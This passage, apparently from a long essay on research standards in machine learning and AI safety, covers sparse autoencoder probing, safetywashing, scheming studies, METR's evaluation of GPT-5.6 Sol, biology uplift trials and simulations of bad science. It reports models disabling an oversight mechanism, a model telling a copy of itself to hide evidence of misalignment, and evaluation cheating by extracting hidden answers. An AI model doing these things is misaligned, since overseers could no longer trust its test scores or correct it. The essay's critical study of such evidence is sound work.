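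Kantamneni and colleagues investigated why an earlier result by Bricken and colleagues had slightly favoured sparse autoencoders. The earlier work used a single dataset and took each feature's highest value anywhere in the text. When Kantamneni and colleagues also took the highest values, the share of tasks on which autoencoder probes beat the ordinary methods rose from 2.2% to 19.6%. But the ordinary methods still used only the last word. When the baseline could also draw on the whole text, the share fell to 8.7%, so the apparent advantage came largely from a weak baseline. The three percentages rest on very few wins, since they fit one, nine and four out of 46 tasks (own calculation).

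In *Takeaways From Our Recent Work on SAE Probing*, a blog post about the paper, the researchers say promising results "tricked" them at first, but the improvements disappeared whenever they found a strong baseline. They had wanted sparse autoencoders to beat the baselines. They call the paper's results "substantially more negative" than those in a blog post they wrote about the project a few months earlier.

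In 2025 Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind reported a similar failure on a task closer to safety: detecting harmful requests, including ones that users had disguised with tricks absent from the training data. An ordinary linear probe was nearly perfect. A probe restricted to about 20 sparse autoencoder features fitted the training data but did distinctly worse on the new tricks, and training the autoencoder further on chat data closed only about half the gap. The team made work on sparse autoencoders a lower priority but kept them as a tool.

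Sam Marks, another interpretability researcher, objected in the comments that the experiment didn't test the main claims about sparse autoencoders. Even if an autoencoder split a model's activity perfectly into concepts, a probe restricted to a few of those concepts might not generalise better than one that uses all of the activity. One of the DeepMind researchers replied that the decision was based on several failed applications, and that good uses should be easier to find if the method were as good as people had hoped.

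Marks seems right that the experiment is good evidence that a linear probe is the better detector of harmful requests, but much weaker evidence that the features are meaningless. *Position: Use Sparse Autoencoders to Discover Unknowns*, a 2025 position paper, argues that sparse autoencoders failed in applications where people already knew which concept they were looking for, but may be better suited to finding concepts that nobody thought of.

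Some evidence supports this narrower claim. The DeepMind team used autoencoder features to notice formatting differences, such as prompts ending in brackets, that revealed which of their prompts were harmful. Kantamneni and colleagues used a feature to find that the AI-written texts in one dataset usually ended in a full stop and the human-written ones in a space. But they made the same discovery with an ordinary classifier, so claims about discovery also need a baseline.

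This episode also complicates the complaint about blogs. The DeepMind team said it didn't consider the results in its post a good fit for a paper. A conference might never have published them, whereas on the blog a serious objection appeared on the same page as the claim.

### What a model "knows"

Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) made an earlier and more ambitious claim about model internals in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision*. Their method was meant to find what a model knows, even when its answers are wrong, without being told which answers are right. It looks for a direction in the model's activity that behaves as truth should, for example by assigning opposite values to a statement and its negation. Across six models and ten sets of questions, the method was 4% more accurate on average than asking the model directly, and it stayed accurate when a prompt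 pushed the model to answer wrongly.

Truth is not the only property that flips when a statement is negated. For 20 statements and their negations, there are $2^{20}$, or about a million, ways to label one of each pair true and the other false, and all of them meet the condition (own calculation). Most of these labelings don't correspond to any direction in the model's activity, but some incorrect ones might. For instance, what the speaker in the text believes also flips when the statement is negated. *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery* (Farquhar et al., 2023) raised this problem and argued that such methods find whichever suitable property is most prominent.

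The accuracy that Burns and colleagues measured is still valid despite this criticism, but it doesn't show that the direction represents what the model knows. On ordinary test questions, the truth is nearly always the same as what a well-informed person would say, so a direction that tracked either one would score about equally well. Safety researchers care most about the cases where the two differ.

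### Safety scores that follow general ability

A company may report that its new model does better on a safety benchmark and credit its safety work for the improvement. *Safetywashing* (Ren et al., 2024) compared safety benchmarks with measures of general ability across dozens of models and found that many of the safety scores rose with general ability and with the amount of computation used in training. The paper uses "safetywashing" to mean presenting such gains as progress in safety.

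In these cases, the higher score may be accurate, but the claim about what caused it may be false. Suppose a company's old model scored 70 on a safety benchmark, its new one scores 80, and other models with the same general ability as the new one average 79. The company's safety work might then account for only one point of the ten-point gain.

Ren and colleagues would define safety research by goals that researchers can separate from general ability. A model that makes fewer dangerous mistakes does seem safer in that respect, whatever the reason, but someone deciding which safety project to fund still needs to know how much of the improvement would have happened anyway.

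### Evidence for scheming

An AI system is scheming if it secretly and strategically pursues goals its developers don't want. In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) compare research on scheming with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, and say they take the risk of scheming seriously.

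The ape research began with striking anecdotes. A chimpanzee named Washoe learned 132 signs, and when she first saw a swan she signed "water bird". This looked like a new compound word, but she may have been naming the water and then the bird. The psychologist Herbert Terrace later recorded every interaction between his own chimpanzee, Nim, and its trainers. He found that the trainers were unconsciously cueing the signs they hoped to see, and that Nim's longest "sentence" used 16 signs to beg for an orange. Funding for the field collapsed after he published.

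Summerfield and colleagues argue that the scheming literature similarly relies on too many anecdotes, uses too few control conditions, and does not clearly define scheming. In one study they discuss, researchers told a model to achieve its goal "at all costs" and then let it discover that its developers wanted something else. Some models disabled an oversight mechanism. They may have been scheming or just following a forceful instruction. To tell these apart, researchers have to run the same scenario without the instruction and compare how often models disable the mechanism.

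The criticism doesn't apply equally to every study. Summerfield and colleagues themselves report that one study compared models that deliberately underperform with models given control instructions, and that another compared models that had been told about retraining with models that hadn't. Anecdotes also have some value, because a single well-documented case is enough to refute the claim that no current model would behave in a certain way, although it can't show how common the behaviour is or what caused it.

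Some later evidence comes from outside staged scenarios. In June, METR (2026), an independent organisation that evaluates AI models, reported on incidents that OpenAI had found while monitoring its own use of GPT-5.6 Sol. They included attempts by the model to instruct another copy of itself to conceal evidence of misalignment. This partly answers the worry that researchers' prompts produce the behaviour. But METR's post gives no figures for how often such incidents happened, so the objection to anecdotes still applies.

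### Three answers to one measurement

METR also tried to measure GPT-5.6 Sol's capability using its usual metric, the 50% time horizon, which is the length of task, in hours of skilled human work, that a model completes half the time. But the model often cheated, for instance by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer. METR detected more cheating than in any other public model it had tested with the same basic setup. It published three results, with these attempts counted as failures, ignored, or counted as successes.

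| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failures (METR's standard method) | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Leave out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the reliable range of the tasks |

The highest estimate is at least 24 times the lowest (own calculation). Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* notes that the 11.3-hour estimate would put the model about level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6. If METR had published only the 270-hour estimate, the model would have looked like a huge leap.

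METR says none of the three is a robust measurement. It still concluded that the model was not far beyond the state of the art, based on the long-term trend and other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared. That conclusion therefore depends partly on scores from the company under evaluation, which also had to approve the post before publication. METR says the review didn't change its conclusions, and that readers shouldn't treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight.

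### A null result from a biology laboratory

Many people worry that language models could help beginners make biological weapons. Models do well on written biology tests and help people with them. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (2026) reports that novices with access to language models were "4.16× more accurate" on computer-based tasks than novices with only the internet. Accuracy rose from about 5% to 17%, which is a large effect but a factor of only about 3.4 (own calculation), so the 4.16 figure appears to be a ratio of odds.

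Laboratory work also requires practical skill. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) randomly assigned 153 people with little laboratory experience to work with or without language models for eight weeks. The preregistered main outcome was completing three core laboratory tasks. Four of the 77 people with language models completed all three (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%).

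The models may still have helped, despite this null result. The ratio between the two success rates was 0.79, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If access to the models truly doubled the success rate from 6.6%, a trial of this size would have only about a 30% chance of a significant result. For an 80% chance, the rate would have to more than triple, to about 22% (own calculations).

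Hong and colleagues report a null result as their main finding, though a less careful team could have presented their secondary result on cell culture as a success. Among people who attended at least 35 of the 39 sessions, 79.7% of those with language models completed the cell culture task, compared with 62.5% of those without (p = 0.025). But they tested four tasks in this way, and a standard correction would lower the significance threshold to 0.0125 (own calculation), which this result does not meet.

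Other results hint at a modest benefit. The group with language models was ahead at 21 of 22 monitored steps, though the steps aren't independent evidence, because anyone who reaches a late step has usually passed the earlier ones. After seeing the data, Hong and colleagues fitted a statistical model to all the tasks together and estimated an improvement by a factor of 1.4 on a typical task, with a range from 0.74 to 2.62. The trial tested language models from mid-2025, and companies had released stronger ones by the time the paper appeared in February 2026.

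### False alarms and missed dangers

Researchers who wrongly conclude that a model is scheming raise a false alarm, whereas if they wrongly conclude that a tool detects scheming, people may trust the tool and miss a real case. Both errors are false positives, but their consequences are so different that it makes little sense to require the same standard of evidence for both.

For alarms, a lax test can be better than a strict one even though more of its positive results are false. Suppose that researchers investigate 1,000 possible dangers, of which 100 are real (own calculations):

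| | Strict test | Lax test |
|---|---|---|
| False-positive rate | 5% | 20% |
| Power | 50% | 90% |
| False alarms | 45 | 180 |
| Missed dangers | 50 | 10 |
| Share of alarms that are false | 47% | 67% |

The lax test raises 135 more false alarms and misses 40 fewer dangers. It is the better choice if missing a danger costs more than about 3.4 times as much as a false alarm. More generally, if a false alarm costs $C_F$ and a missed danger costs $C_M$, a precaution is worth taking when the probability of danger is above

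$$\frac{C_F}{C_F + C_M}$$

If missing a real danger is 20 times as bad as a false alarm, it makes sense to act once the probability of danger exceeds about 5%. A company could then reasonably delay a release over a danger that probably isn't real, but it would still be wrong to publish that danger as an established finding.

False alarms also do harm. They can lead to useless restrictions, and people may stop listening, as funders did with ape language. A second, more careful test avoids much of this harm. If researchers retested the 270 alarms from the lax test using a test with a false-positive rate of 5% and power of 90%, 81 real dangers and 9 false alarms would remain. The two tests together would miss 19 dangers, fewer than the 50 that the strict test misses on its own (own calculation, assuming the two tests make independent errors).

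That assumption may fail if a model can recognise a test and behave well because of it. METR found it somewhat reassuring that GPT-5.6 Sol's cheating was so easy to see, because worse tendencies would probably have been visible too. METR says it could become more worried if a future model showed far fewer faults, since the model might have learned to evade detection. In that case, repeating the same test would miss the faults again. METR thinks ruling this out requires deep access to a company's internal systems, which an ordinary evaluation before release doesn't provide.

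## How competition between laboratories spreads weak methods

In 1962 the psychologist Jacob Cohen warned that most experiments in his field were too small to detect the effects they tested for. Other psychologists often cited and repeated the warning for decades, but the experiments did not improve. *The natural selection of bad science* (Smaldino and McElreath, 2016) collected 44 reviews of statistical power in the social and behavioural sciences from 1960 to 2011. On average, a study had a 24% chance of detecting a small effect, and this figure did not rise over the period.

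Five decades of warnings have not helped, which suggests that ignorance alone doesn't explain why researchers use weak methods. Smaldino and McElreath argue that rewards for publishing sustain these methods through cultural evolution, in which natural selection acts on habits instead of genes. This requires that research methods vary, that they affect a researcher's success, and that other people copy them.

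Suppose two supervisors both believe in their methods, but one is satisfied with small experiments and finishes three papers in the time the other needs for one. The faster supervisor's students leave with longer publication lists, get more of the permanent jobs and teach her method to their own students. The method spreads even though nobody has cheated or thought about incentives.

### A model without cheating

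Smaldino and McElreath built a simulation to check that this argument works. It contains 100 laboratories, and each has a level of effort $e$ between 1 and 100, which stands for the care it takes. The simulation repeats the following steps:

1. Each lab starts a study with probability $h = 1 - 0.2\log_{10} e$, so careful labs start fewer studies.
2. The lab picks a new hypothesis, which has a 10% chance of being true whatever the lab does. (Stewart and Plotkin (2020), in *The natural selection of good science*, later let labs improve this chance.)
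3. The lab tests the hypothesis. If it is true, the result is positive with probability $W$, the lab's power. If it is false, the result is positive with probability $\alpha = W/(1+(1-W)e)$.
4. The lab publishes every positive result and no negative ones. Each paper earns it one point.
5. One lab closes and a new one replaces it. The simulation draws ten labs at random and closes the oldest. It then draws another ten, and the new lab copies the one with the most points. Occasionally the copy's effort differs slightly from the original's.

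The formula for the false-positive rate, $\alpha$, reflects that a lab can detect every true hypothesis by declaring all hypotheses true. With a power of 1, the false-positive rate is therefore also 1, regardless of effort. At any lower power, more effort reduces the rate. The labs start with a power of 0.8 and an effort of 75, which gives the conventional false-positive rate of 5%.

In the first experiment, effort was fixed and power could change. Power and the false-positive rate both rose to 1, so every lab found support for every hypothesis it tested, and 90% of the published results were false (own calculation). Smaldino and McElreath call this case unrealistic because no lab could do this without being caught.

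It also fits poorly with their own evidence that power in real studies is low. They reply that "power" in the model covers the whole investigation. A researcher with a small sample who tries several analyses until one gives a positive result has low statistical power but a good chance of finding support for a hypothesis, whether it is true or false.

In the second experiment, they held power at 0.8 and let effort change. Effort fell almost to its minimum. The reason is visible from what a lab can expect at different levels of effort (own calculations from the model's formulas):

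| Effort | Studies per step | False-positive rate | Papers per step | Share of papers that are false |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 75 | 0.62 | 5% | 0.08 | 36% |
| 15 | 0.76 | 20% | 0.20 | 69% |
| 1 | 1.00 | 67% | 0.68 | 88% |

In this model, a lab with minimal effort publishes 8.7 times as many papers as one with an effort of 75. Only a factor of 1.6 comes from working faster, and the remaining factor of 5.4 comes from getting positive results in a larger share of studies. Careless labs would therefore publish more even if care took no time.

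The careless lab also publishes more true results, 0.08 per step compared with 0.05, so someone who judged labs by their number of true results would still prefer it. It does harm because it publishes 7.5 false results for every true one, and readers can't tell which is which (own calculations).

The incentive to cut effort grows as effort falls. Cutting effort from 75 to 74 yields only 0.6% more papers, but cutting it from 10 to 9 yields almost 7% more (own calculation). Barnett, Zardo and Graves (2018), in *Randomly auditing research labs could be an affordable way to improve research*, rebuilt the simulation and saw this acceleration. In many runs, the false-positive rate rose slowly from 5% for a long time and then jumped to 67%. Only 0.2% of runs avoided the collapse.

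### Why replication didn't help

Smaldino and McElreath then let labs replicate published results, on terms that should have favoured careful labs. Labs could publish every replication, whatever its outcome, and earned half a point for each. A lab whose original result failed to replicate lost 100 points, the value of 100 papers. Effort declined more slowly but still reached its minimum, even when half of all studies were replications.

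To find out why, they switched off the evolution and compared 50 careful labs (effort 75) with 50 careless ones (effort 15). With enough replication, the careful labs scored better on average because fewer of their results failed to replicate. But some careless labs were lucky enough to avoid these failures, and they had the highest scores. If new labs copy only the top performers, the careless method can spread even though it does worse on average.

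As a rough calculation, suppose that 1% of studies are replications. Over the 110 steps of the comparison, a careless lab publishes about 22 papers and a careful lab about 9. About half of the careless labs and 84% of the careful ones have no failed replication. After penalties, the average score is about -44 for careless labs and -9 for careful ones, but the highest-scoring lab in a random draw of ten is careless more than nine times in ten (own calculations).

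This explanation works only if many careless labs avoid failed replications. If 10% of studies were replications, a careless lab would have six or seven failed replications on average, and almost none would avoid them entirely (own calculation). The explanation therefore doesn't account for why effort still collapsed in the full simulation when half of all studies were replications.

Frequent replication probably does little in the full simulation because the simulation picks results to replicate at random from a literature of up to a million entries. If half of all studies are replications and labs still work at an effort of 75, the labs together run about 31 replications per step. Once the literature is full, a given result has about a 0.3% chance of being picked within 100 steps, roughly the lifetime of a lab (own calculation). Most labs would therefore close before anyone checked their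 work. Real researchers mostly replicate recent results, as Smaldino and McElreath point out, so frequent replication might work better in reality than in their simulation.

The same two researchers, McElreath and Smaldino, had reached a more hopeful conclusion a year earlier, in 2015, with a model in which the quality of tests never changes. Each hypothesis has a tally, the number of published positive results minus the number of published negative ones. The tallies of true hypotheses tend to rise and those of false ones tend to fall, so replication gradually separates them. With a base rate of 10%, power of 80% and a false-positive rate of 5%, most hypotheses with a tally of two are true. In a more pessimistic scenario with a very low base rate, the tally must reach five or more before most hypotheses are true.

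In that model, the replication rate hardly affects how trustworthy a given tally is. It mainly affects how many hypotheses ever reach a high one. Leaving negative results on new hypotheses unpublished also does little harm, and often helps, because replicators then don't waste time on ideas that have already failed. (McElreath and Smaldino suspect that this exaggerates the benefit, since the model ignores the effort that teams waste by unknowingly repeating each other's failures.)

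Replication separates true from false hypotheses because true ones pass the test more often. In the hopeful case, they pass 16 times as often, so each successful replication multiplies the odds that a hypothesis is true by 16. When effort has collapsed and the false-positive rate is 67%, they pass only 1.2 times as often, and a published result would need about 11 successful replications in a row to reach even odds of being true (own calculations). McElreath and Smaldino ended the 2015 paper by worrying that a lack of replication might select for methods that inflate false positives, a possibility examined in the 2016 model.

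### An error in the simulation

In another version of the 2016 simulation, the share of labs' studies that were replications could also evolve, starting from 1%. Smaldino and McElreath reported that it rose slowly to about 8% while effort collapsed.

*Replication of the natural selection of bad science* (Kohrt, Smaldino and colleagues, 2023) describes an attempt to reproduce the original study's results with a new program. The programmer worked from the published description and didn't look at the original code until the first version was finished. The original researchers joined later to discuss the findings. The new program reproduced four of the five figures with simulation results, but not the figure for evolving replication.

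The original program mistakenly used the starting replication rate of 1% for every lab, whatever rate the lab had evolved. The reported rise to 8% was an artefact, because random changes could not push the rate below zero but had plenty of room to raise it.

With the mistake corrected, nearly all studies were replications after about 730,000 steps. Labs then returned to testing new hypotheses, and the false-positive rate again ended at 67%.

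The points available for each kind of study explain this detour. At an effort of 75, a study of a new hypothesis has a 12.5% chance of producing a paper worth one point, while a replication is certain to produce one worth half a point. Replication earns four times as many points on average. But labs can publish a replication whatever it finds, so they gain nothing from doing it carefully and can do more by working faster. Effort therefore falls. Below an effort of about 3.6 (own calculations, leaving out the penalties), more than half of all studies of new hypotheses come out positive, so they earn more on average than replications.

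The main conclusion held, but the explanation for it changed. At first, replication itself caused effort to fall, because labs in the model earned rewards for the number of replications they did, regardless of quality. A real funder who paid researchers per replication could create the same problem.

Rerunning the original program would have reproduced the wrong curve, and Kohrt and colleagues doubt that an ordinary code review would have found the mistake.

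Independent programs can confirm that the conclusions follow from the assumptions, but not that the assumptions are right. Smaldino and McElreath did not publish a full sensitivity analysis, but they expect their result to hold if negative results are harder to publish or if lower effort increases output. Higginson and Munafò's model, which is built differently, gives their result some support. According to *Simple changes of individual studies can improve the reproducibility*, Higginson and Munafò found that researchers who want to advance their careers do best by chasing new results with small studies with only 10 to 40% power.

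### Funding and audits

Funders can change their rules faster than universities can change how they hire. Smaldino, Turner and Contreras Kallens (2019) added money to the model in *Open science and modified funding lotteries can impede the natural selection of bad science*. Each study costs one unit, and labs have to win grants to continue. New labs still copy those with the most papers.

When grants went to the applicants with the most papers, false positives increased rapidly. Under a pure lottery, they increased more slowly but eventually reached the same level. A lottery favours neither productive nor careful labs, so hiring pressure still determines the outcome.

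A lottery that excluded labs with high false-positive rates worked much better. Even a lenient limit, which excluded only labs with false-positive rates of at least 30%, often cut the false discovery rate by 60% compared with a pure lottery. The screening worked less well when grants were very large, because labs that won one early could publish for a long time without being checked again.

Two other popular reforms did little on their own. Publishing negative results helped only when they counted about as much as positive ones. Better peer review helped only when reviewers caught nearly all errors. Good but imperfect review improved the published literature without improving the labs' methods, since careless labs could make up for rejected papers by submitting more.

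Two of the model's assumptions favour the screened lottery. The first is that the funder knows each lab's false-positive rate, which nobody can observe directly. Smaldino and colleagues acknowledge that rigour is hard to judge. The second is that working carefully doesn't slow a lab down, although it did in the 2016 model. The researchers left out this slowdown for simplicity and expect that including it would make the reforms less effective.

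Barnett and colleagues instead simulated random audits, in which auditors examined established labs and closed those whose false-positive rate was in the worst third. Auditing 1.94% of papers prevented the collapse in 95% of runs. They estimated that auditing this share of papers funded by the US National Institutes of Health would cost about $16 million a year.

Most of the benefit, however, came from assuming that the audited lab and the labs related to it would raise their effort by 5 points after each audit, when a typical random change was about 1 point. Barnett and colleagues say that only a trial could show whether real labs would respond like this. In *The Cultural Evolution of Science*, a review of such models, Wu, O'Connor and Smaldino (2022) also consider it fairly unrealistic that auditors could measure false-positive rates accurately.

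### Does the model fit machine learning?

The first assumption to check is that success depends on the number of papers, and the best evidence for it comes from outside machine learning. Biologists hired by the French research organisation CNRS in 2005 had 12.5 papers on average, while those hired in 2013 had 22. Newly hired cognitive psychologists in Canada had 10 papers in 2006–2011 and 28 by 2016.

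*Position: The Current AI Conference Model is Unsustainable!* counts 21,400 AI publications in 2024 and projects more than 65,000 a year by 2030. This growth doesn't show that employers reward researchers for publishing more, because a growing field produces more papers even if employers don't count them. One widely used method may also do more for a career than ten ordinary papers.

Rewarding prominent papers might not solve the problem. Smaldino and McElreath expect it to add selection for surprising results, which are more often false. Success in machine learning may depend more on benchmark scores than on paper counts. *Position: There Are Futures That Benchmark-Driven AI Cannot See* describes benchmarks as the field's selection environment and quotes the researcher Benjamin Recht's comparison of machine learning practice to "a massively parallel genetic algorithm". If careless comparisons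 produce higher scores, selection for scores would favour carelessness, as selection for paper counts does. This is an argument by analogy, with no fitted model to support it.

Being careful may slow a lab down more in machine learning than in the model of competing labs, where a lab with an effort of 75 is 1.6 times slower than the fastest. Training ten models with different seeds takes ten times as much computing as training one. If careful labs were ten times slower, the careless lab would publish 54 times as many papers as a careful one, instead of 8.7 times as many (own calculation). AI writing tools could widen the gap, because they make papers quicker to write but don't reduce the computing needed for the extra training runs. *Tenure Under Pressure* (2025), a simulation study of AI's effects on academic publishing, warns that researchers already produce manuscripts faster than reviewers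 can handle them.

The second assumption is that researchers copy successful groups. *Prestige drives epistemic inequality in the diffusion of scientific ideas* (Morgan, Economou and colleagues, 2018) examines the careers of 5,032 faculty members at all 205 US departments that grant doctorates in computer science. It reports that new hires helped to spread five popular research topics, which gave ideas from elite universities an advantage. This is good evidence that topics spread through hiring, but it doesn't show that careful or careless habits do.

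Methods also spread between laboratories without anyone changing jobs, because machine learning researchers copy each other's code and settings. Several papers, for instance, took their AdamW settings from the GPT-3 recipe and so had the same weak baseline. Copying spreads methods faster than training new students does, but it can also spread good habits. If a popular evaluation program ran ten seeds by default, many researchers would use ten seeds without having to be convinced.

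The third assumption is that reviewers can't recognize false positives and that careless labs rarely suffer for them. This largely matches the conferences that Schaeffer and colleagues describe, and a failed replication surely hurts a machine learning group much less than losing 100 papers would.

Sound work might still get more citations. Serra-Garcia and Gneezy had earlier concluded that papers that fail to replicate are cited more, but *Does the Market of Citations Reward Reproducible Work?* (2022) reanalyzed their data and reached a different conclusion. If reliable papers do get more credit, selection for weak methods should be slower than in the model, where a false result gets the same credit as a true one until someone refutes it.

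Industry adds a pressure that the 2016 model doesn't include. A company that trains a large model with a useless method wastes money, so it has a reason to test the method carefully first. This should favour methods that work, at least where the company can measure the benefit. Companies have much less reason to test claims about risks that don't affect sales.

Commercial funding can also select for bad science. Wu and colleagues describe a model by Holman and Bruner in which a company funds scientists whose methods happen to favour its product. The funded scientists publish more and train more students, so their methods spread even if nobody changes their opinion or falsifies anything. Holman and Bruner cite research on drugs for irregular heartbeats as a real example. An AI company could have the same effect by funding only safety researchers whose tests its models tend to pass, even if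 it chose them for other reasons.

The model also predicts that standards fall over time, but the evidence for this is weak. Even the 44 reviews of statistical power show that power stayed flat. In machine learning, even according to an essay in ACM Queue's *Research for Practice* that criticizes the field's bad habits, standards for reproducibility had advanced a great deal over the previous decade. Better code sharing doesn't prove that researchers tune their baselines better, but it is hard to reconcile with a simple decline in standards. Selection for weak methods may exist but be weaker than other forces, such as conference rules and cheaper computing.

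Nobody seems to have fitted these models to data on machine learning laboratories. Wu and colleagues wrote in 2022 that the models had led to relatively little new empirical work in any field. A direct test would need a measure of how careful each group is, such as how many seeds it runs and how thoroughly it tunes baselines. Researchers could then check whether less careful groups publish more, and whether their former students work the same way.

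## Choosing among hypotheses compared with easy access to better ones

In the 2016 model of competing laboratories, careful labs run stricter tests but draw their hypotheses from the same pool as everyone else. Alexander Stewart and Joshua Plotkin found this odd. In *Inexactitude in Science*, a blog post about their own paper, they explain that much of their research effort goes into building mathematical models to decide which hypotheses to test. They changed the 2016 model so that effort also improves a lab's hypotheses, and high effort could then persist despite the pressure to publish.

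Better hypotheses would be useful even without this effect. Smaldino reports that in his earlier model with McElreath, the base rate of true hypotheses and the false-positive rate had by far the largest influence on whether a published result was true. He concludes that reforms should try to raise the base rate. Stewart and Plotkin claim that it also matters how labs get better hypotheses, contrary to what that reasoning suggests. In their model, labs that can choose between a good and a bad set of hypotheses, at a cost, end up doing better science than labs that get the good set at no cost.

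Their article appeared in *Nature Human Behaviour* in May 2021. The equations and simulations described here are those of the 2020 preprint.

### One kind of effort with two effects

Each lab has an effort $e$ of 1 or more. The probability that the hypothesis it tests is true is

$$b(e) = \frac{b_0 + b_1(e-1)}{e}$$

A lab that makes no special effort ($e = 1$) has a base rate of $b_0$, and more effort raises the base rate toward a ceiling of $b_1$. For example, if $b_0$ is 1% and $b_1$ is 25%, an effort of 2 gives a base rate of 13% and an effort of 7 gives about 22%. The effort might go into reading the literature or working out what a theory predicts.

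The same $e$ also determines how strict the lab's tests are. The power $w$ and the false-positive rate $\alpha$ are

$$w(e) = \frac{Ve}{1+\gamma(e-1)} \qquad \alpha(e) = \frac{V}{\theta}\cdot\frac{1+(\theta-1)e}{1+(\theta-V)(e-1)}$$

$V$ is the efficacy of the lab's techniques, between 0 and 1. Higher efficacy always produces more positive results, so competition drives it up to 1. With an efficacy of 1 and minimum effort, the false-positive rate and power are both 100%, so the lab declares every hypothesis true. As effort increases, the false-positive rate falls towards $1/\theta$, the lowest rate that the field's methods can achieve. Power falls towards $1/\gamma$, because a stricter lab also rejects some true hypotheses.

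Labs publish only positive results, and effort slows them down. If nobody replicates anything, a lab's output of papers is

$$(1-\eta\log_{10} e)\,\bigl[\,b\,w + (1-b)\,\alpha\,\bigr]$$

where $\eta$ sets how much effort slows the lab. The bracket adds up its true and false positives per study.

Effort therefore has three disadvantages for a lab that wants papers. The lab does fewer studies, fewer false hypotheses pass its tests, and if $\gamma$ is above 1, fewer true ones pass too. The only benefit is that more of the hypotheses it tests are true.

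### The three simulations

Stewart and Plotkin simulated 100 labs without replication, with $\theta$ at 25, so the lowest possible false-positive rate was 4%. The simulation repeatedly picks two labs at random, and one may copy the other's methods. It is more likely to do so if the other has had a higher average payoff over its lifetime. Now and then a lab's effort changes by one unit, up or down. They ran each of three versions 1,000 times:

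- With only weak hypotheses available (1% true), effort fell to its minimum and labs ended up declaring everything true.
- With only strong hypotheses available (25% true), the same thing happened.
- When labs could use effort to move from the weak hypotheses towards the strong ones, effort rose from its starting level and stayed high, and the false-positive rate stayed near 4%.

The labs in the last version have slightly worse hypotheses than the labs with free access at any finite effort. They do better only because they keep working carefully.

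### Why small cuts in effort stop paying

With an efficacy of 1, a lab's true positives per study are

$$b\,w = \frac{b_0+b_1(e-1)}{1+\gamma(e-1)}$$

The number of true positives rises with effort only if $b_1$ is greater than $\gamma b_0$. With free access, $b_0$ and $b_1$ are equal and $\gamma$ is at least 1, so more effort can never increase the number of true positives. More effort also always reduces the number of false positives and takes time. A lab with free access can therefore publish more by cutting effort, whatever its current level of effort and however good the hypotheses are. When a lab chooses among hypotheses, however, more effort can produce enough extra true positives to outweigh the lost false positives and the time.

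To calculate the size of these effects, we need values for $\gamma$ and $\eta$, which the preprint doesn't state for its simulations. The calculations below assume that $\gamma$ is 1, so careful labs detect every true hypothesis, and that $\eta$ is 0.2, as in the 2016 model. These values are a guess, but they reproduce the 8% threshold that Stewart and Plotkin report for a good-science equilibrium. Their published *Simulation code* (2021) would show whether they used the same values.

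| Effort | False-positive rate | Base rate with choice | Output with choice | Share false with choice | Output with free access | Share false with free access |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | 1% | 1.00 | 99% | 1.00 | 75% |
| 2 | 7.8% | 13% | 0.186 | 34% | 0.290 | 19% |
| 4 | 5.3% | 19% | 0.205 | 18% | 0.255 | 14% |
| 7 | 4.7% | 21.6% | 0.210 | 14.5% | 0.237 | 12.3% |
| 20 | 4.2% | 23.8% | 0.200 | 11.9% | 0.208 | 11.2% |

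(All figures are own calculations from the formulas above. "Share false" is the false discovery rate.)

When labs have easy access to better hypotheses, output falls steadily as effort increases. When they choose among hypotheses instead, output drops sharply at first, rises again to a peak at an effort of about 7, and then declines slowly. A lab at the peak produces fewer papers if it becomes slightly more or less careful.

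Suppose a lab that can choose among hypotheses cuts its effort from 7 to 6. It can do 1.6% more studies, and its laxer tests let through a few more false hypotheses. But a smaller share of its hypotheses are true, so each study is 1.7% less likely to yield a paper. The lab therefore publishes 0.17% fewer papers. A lab with free access to better hypotheses that makes the same cut publishes 2% more (own calculations).

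The loss is only 0.17%, and even at an effort of 4, a lab with choice publishes about 2% less than at the peak. So selection for the ideal level of effort is weak.

### What "better than access" means

Stewart and Plotkin's claim that choosing among hypotheses gives fewer false results than free access to better ones holds only once each system has settled down. Labs with choice can then stay at an effort of 7, where 14.5% of results are false, while labs with free access sink to an effort of 1, where 75% are. The claim is easy to misread as saying that hypotheses are more reliable if someone worked to find them. At any given level of effort, free access is at least as good as choice. At an effort of 7, it gives 12.3% false results instead of 14.5%.

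If effort still collapses when labs can choose their hypotheses, a larger share of their results is false than when they have easy access to better hypotheses. The labs no longer bother to choose, so only 1% of the hypotheses they test are true, and they declare all of them confirmed. That makes 99% of their results false, compared with 75% under easy access.

Counting only true results changes the ranking again. The collapsed labs with free access produce 0.25 true results per step, while the careful labs with choice produce about 0.18. But the collapsed labs produce three false results for every true one, and the careful labs produce about one false result for every six true ones (own calculations). Someone who could easily retest everything might prefer the collapsed labs' literature, but ordinary readers would prefer that of the careful labs.

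The abstract of Stewart and Plotkin's article says that theory can "restore high effort", which is true in the model only if effort is above a tipping point of about 1.7 (own calculation). Between that point and the peak at 7, labs that try a little harder publish more, so effort rises. Below it, labs that try a little less publish more, so effort falls to the minimum of 1. Choosing hypotheses better can therefore keep effort high, but it can't rescue a field that has already collapsed, where a lab that raised its effort from 1 to 2 would lose more than 80% of its papers.

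In Stewart and Plotkin's model, theory that everyone can use can increase the share of false results. They distinguish two ways in which theory helps: it can give all researchers easier access to strong hypotheses, or it can help labs that put in effort to find them. The first raises $b_0$, the base rate for labs that make no effort, while the second depends on the gap between $b_0$ and the ceiling, $b_1$. Suppose that a new theory raises $b_0$ from 1% to 12%, while $b_1$ stays at 25%. The good-science equilibrium then disappears, because choosing carefully no longer adds enough. Labs stop making an effort, and the share of false results rises from 14.5% to 88% (own calculation). If the theory also raised $b_1$ to 50%, the equilibrium would survive. Easier access therefore does harm in this model only when it narrows the gap between what careless and careful labs can find.

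### Conditions for the good-science equilibrium

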